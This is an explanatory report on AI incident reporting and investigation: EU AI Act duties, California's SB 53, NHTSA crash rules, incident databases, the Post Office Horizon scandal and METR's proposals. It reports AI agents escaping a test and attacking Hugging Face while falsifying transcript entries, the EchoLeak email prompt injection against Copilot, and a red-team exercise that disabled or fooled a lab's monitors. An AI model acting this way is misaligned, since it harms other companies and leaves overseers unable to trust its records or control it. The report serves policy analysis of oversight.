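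These duties don't apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to give companies more time. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending regulation also exempts systems already on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore never have to log anything under the Act. The architecture firm's supplier wouldn't have to either, because tidying a shared drive is not a high-risk use.

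### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). If a deployer cannot reach the provider within 24 hours, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

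The provider then has to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule may matter more to an investigator than the deadline, because a quick repair can destroy evidence. If the supplier fixed its file-listing tool on Monday morning without keeping the old version, nobody could test whether the cut-off names had caused the deletion.

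Article 73's practical starting date is less clear. White & Case says the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* says it applies from 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the general starting date unchanged. But the article defining high-risk systems is in Chapter III, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that most of that chapter is delayed. Older systems are also exempt from the whole Act, with few exceptions. Together, these provisions suggest that the reporting duty is formally in force but binds almost nobody before December 2027. A regulator might read them differently, and providers would then have to report on systems they have no duty to log.

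The law also has to define what counts as a failure. Under the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance, an incident or malfunction can include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. The faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 would fit this description. But a malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms, and thousands of slightly worse answers might never do so.

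Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to track, document and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft that asked for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis, but they note that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, update its report every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

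The Hugging Face attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but most of the attacking agents ran an unreleased model, and the Act does not apply to research and testing on a model before its release. It is unclear whether that exemption still holds when a test escapes and damages another company.

The 2026 amendment gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office now receives reports of serious incidents for most systems in which one company makes both the model and the product around it. It can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and retain data. It can also enter business premises, copy records and question staff, and it can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses. These powers are much stronger than those METR had at OpenAI. But an order to retain data cannot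 recover what a company has already deleted, and the Office can inspect only premises in the EU.

### Reporting duties in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, who must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. SB 53 does not require logs, but a company that redacts its published safety documents must keep the unredacted information for five years.

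The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by a stolen model or by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack could fall only under this last category. Some agents falsified entries in their transcripts, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI, but a company could reasonably argue that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) likewise points out that lawmakers have yet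 to deal with serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

US rules for cars require reports at a much lower level of harm. Since 2021 a standing order from NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was active within the previous 30 seconds. It also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed together, though for a smaller set of crashes. Companies use the reporting form to list what data exist, such as video, telemetry or a police report, but they don't have to attach the data, so NHTSA has to request logs separately. The order limited the damage from Cruise's incomplete reports only because NHTSA could demand more information.

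| Rule | What a company must keep or report | Who can see it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: logs | Automatic logs, for at least six months | The provider and deployer; authorities on request | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: serious incidents | A report, followed by an investigation | National authorities or the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
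| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | The chain of events and its causes | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, then updates and a final report |
| California's SB 53 | A short description of a critical safety incident | State officials; the public gets anonymised summaries from 2027 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
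| NHTSA's order, as amended in June 2025 | A crash form that says what data exist | NHTSA; the public sees most fields | 5 days for the most serious crashes; monthly for many others |

NHTSA publishes its crash reports, but companies can claim that some fields are confidential. These include the written description of the crash, which is often the most useful field for reconstructing it.

### How a failure gets into a public database

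Many failures fall outside all of these laws, and the public usually learns about them from the press, if at all. Two databases collect these failures. Anyone can submit a link to a published report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether the report describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find, group and classify relevant news articles.

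The OECD entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (August 2026) shows some weaknesses of this approach. It combines incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, although different models attacked different targets on different dates. Its summary is marked as AI-generated, and a disclaimer states that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views. The justification for its classification begins "The article centers on the potential dangers of AI development", so the label depends partly on what a journalist chose to emphasise. An article about the same attacks that focused on the stolen data might have received a different label.

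News coverage favours failures that are easy to write about, such as a fatal crash, a failure at a famous company or a chatbot that insults people. The architecture firm would probably not tell a newspaper that it had lost 14 contracts, because its clients might read about it. People may not notice when a failure that affects them produces plausible but wrong output, and when harm is spread thinly over many people, a reporter may struggle to find anyone to interview. A database that relies heavily on articles in English will also miss failures outside English-speaking countries. The PocketOS deletion became public because the founder wrote about it, and a more cautious founder might have kept it private.

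These databases also contain little information about causes. Ezell and colleagues describe an entry about Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The database's editors attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the training data. They could not tell whether the instructions for people rating the chatbot's answers had introduced the bias, because that would require internal company documents. In another example, one self-driving car crashes because a vehicle ahead brakes unexpectedly, and another crashes because it misreads a stop sign. A database could classify both as collisions that injured people, although they need different fixes.

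### Why counts cannot serve as rates

The number of entries in an incident database depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails, and what share of failures reach the database. People often cite growth in this number as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, but heavier use or more reporting can also raise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give agents a million tasks in one year, one task in 1,000 causes harm, and 2% of the harmful failures reach the database, producing 20 entries. The next year, people assign four million tasks, one in 2,000 causes harm, and 3% of the harmful failures reach the database because journalists have become more interested. That produces 60 entries, three times as many, although each task is half as likely to cause harm.

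Comparisons between companies have the same problem. NHTSA warns that its crash data are not adjusted for how far each company's cars drove, and that companies differ in how they find out about crashes. A manufacturer whose cars automatically signal a collision will report the kinds of crashes that a competitor without this feature would miss, so the company with better records can look more dangerous.

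A second database can help estimate how many incidents are missing, but only incidents of the kinds that such databases tend to record. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one database held 100 incidents, another held 150, and 75 appeared in both, the same method would give a total of 100 × 150 ÷ 75, or 200. The databases together hold 175, so an estimated 25 are missing. This assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. When both databases depend on the press, that assumption fails, and the estimate of 200 covers only the kinds of failure that newspapers report, which leaves out the architecture firm's contracts.

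The databases are still useful for finding precedents. An investigator who suspects that an agent misused a leftover access token can search them for similar cases and read the original sources. One well-documented entry is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A record offers no protection if courts trust it without checking it. The clearest warning is Horizon, an ordinary accounting system, not an AI, that Fujitsu supplied and the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. If Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting based on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought most of these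 prosecutions itself.

In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, entered a single £8,000 cash transfer. The screen did not clear, so the sub-postmaster kept pressing enter, and a fault in Horizon caused it to record the transfer four times. The accounts showed £32,000 arriving, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Nobody had altered the four entries, but they were wrong about what had happened, like the Cruise taxi's record of a side impact.

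English law made errors in computer records hard to challenge. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, argued that it served no useful purpose. Courts then went back to presuming that a machine was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs that a sub-postmaster needed to challenge that presumption. Seema Misra's lawyers asked for information about Horizon's faults several times before a jury convicted her of theft in 2010. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

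The presumption also rests on a mistake about probability. A court needs to know how likely a software error is once a shortfall has appeared, and that likelihood can be high even though established software records most transactions correctly. As an invented example, suppose that each day a bug creates a false shortfall in one branch in 10,000, and theft creates a real one in another branch in 10,000. The software would be free of such errors in 99.99% of branches, yet any particular shortfall would be as likely to come from a bug as from theft. The same reasoning applies to other rare faults that can be mistaken for rare crimes.

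In December 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the version of Horizon in use until about 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that its successor still had a significant number of bugs. He found a material risk that Horizon itself had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

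A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Williams deferred the question of who was responsible to a later volume.

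Reform of the law of evidence has been slower than compensation. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, but left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it, and the presumption was still in force when the consultation closed in April. Restoring the old rule would create work for prosecutors, who would need to certify the software behind every text message and photograph. In 2021 a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included Ladkin proposed a narrower rule, that whoever relies on a disputed record should first disclose the system's known bugs and how its operators handled them. This seems better because it puts the burden on the party that holds the evidence, but it works only if that party has kept a list of known bugs.

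### Which records could reveal which causes

Ezell and colleagues first identify the causes an investigator might need to find, then the records that would reveal them. They divide causes into three groups. System factors come from how a company built the AI, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in the agent's behaviour. The table applies their scheme to the architecture firm's contracts.

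| Record | Causes it could reveal, according to Ezell and colleagues | What it could show about the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, logs of the software around the model, change logs | System factors | Whether the supplier had told the agent to finish tasks without asking questions |
| User's request and outside information | Contextual factors | Whether the employee wrote "old drafts" or "unsigned drafts" |
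| Tool versions, manuals, permissions and known errors | Contextual factors | The 30-character limit, and the agent's permission to delete |
| Reasoning text, answers, actions and their times | All three | Whether the agent wrote down a doubt before it deleted the files |
| Exact model version, settings and access to the model | All three, mainly through replay | How often the agent deletes the contracts when it sees whole names |

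They would not put all of this in every report. A report would name the exact model version and describe the tools. Any logs in it would have private details removed. The developer would keep the full logs and give them to investigators on request.

Their example of what happens without such records is EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories describe this sequence, but they do not show whether the model failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures need different fixes, and outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft fixed the right one.

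The scheme probably relies too heavily on reasoning text, one of the few records it links to all three kinds of cause. The hint experiments showed that such text can leave out what changed an answer. The scheme also omits staff messages and tickets, although Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident research that looks for causes in management. In the Cruise case, messages between employees were the best evidence of who knew about the dragging. A regulator that adopted the list unchanged would get detailed information about the agent but very little about the people who ignored an alert.

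### Independent investigations

According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July 2026 that companies track every incident in which agents act against their users' intentions and let outsiders lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR had documented 44 such incidents in a report two months earlier.

According to METR, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need to read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier examples. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changed, which could show whether training contributed to the Hugging Face attack. They would also assess whether the company's planned fixes addressed the causes. METR expects a full investigation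 to take weeks or months, and suggests doing narrower ones first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

The proposal describes the evidence soundly, but it gives investigators no way to obtain it from an unwilling company. METR had far less access than this in its own investigation at OpenAI. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argues that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in the same way. The article calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

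If the law compelled companies to hand over records, investigators would no longer be limited to what companies choose to share, but Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse these incidents. The EU's amendment offers one way to combine legal power with expertise, by letting the AI Office appoint independent experts to help it use its powers. Researchers like METR's could then examine a company's records under the Office's authority, without worrying about whether the company would invite them back. This would work only for systems the Office supervises, so investigators might still be unable to examine an unreleased research model.

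Laws that set a minimum period for keeping logs do little good if the system under investigation can edit the logs first, so investigators also have to consider whether an agent could have interfered with the records. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's planning notes. According to METR's *Updates*, a similar three-week test at OpenAI in October 2026 also found new weaknesses. METR now argues that companies should protect monitoring tools as critical to security.

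### The objections to keeping and sharing more

Storage cost is the weakest objection, at least for text. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, each containing 100,000 tokens of about four bytes. That is 400 gigabytes a day, or about 73,000 gigabytes over six months. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all of it would cost about $1,500 a month, which is trivial for a company of that size. Backups and searchable indexes would multiply the cost, but it would still be small. Storage cost is a more serious objection for video from cars and for the values a model computes internally, which take up far more space than the text it writes.

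Privacy is a better reason for limits. An agent's transcript may contain a user's medical questions, passwords or correspondence with people who never agreed to use the agent, and the longer it is stored, the longer it is exposed to theft. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a standard period, extending it when an investigation begins, and setting a longer period from the start where failures are more likely or would do more harm, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This is more sensible than a single period for everyone, but it depends on the company identifying risky uses in advance, and the firm's supplier might not have counted tidying a folder as one.

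Companies can also limit who reads a record instead of deleting it. US law forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit sound recordings, but the agency's investigators can listen to all of a recording and publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The same arrangement would suit an agent's transcript and address much of the objection about trade secrets. An investigator can study a company's training methods on its premises and publish only the finding. The danger is that the company decides what counts as secret, as OpenAI did with METR's report. An outside official should settle such disputes, as the AI Office can when a company under investigation disagrees with it about access to the case file.

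The hardest objection is that people will report less, or write less down, if others can use their reports against them. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting incidents. Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report. US pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and those who do so within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Courts cannot admit the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The AI Act gives providers no comparable protection, since the AI Office may use what it collects to enforce the Act, including through fines.

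Protection of this kind should cover only honest reports. If it also covered concealment, Cruise could have claimed it for the reports that left out the dragging. Nor can it be absolute. Seema Misra needed Horizon's error records to defend herself, and a rule that kept such records confidential to encourage Fujitsu's engineers to write them would have left her without them. A person accused on the basis of a computer record should be able to see what the system's operators know about its faults, even if that makes some operators less willing to write them down.
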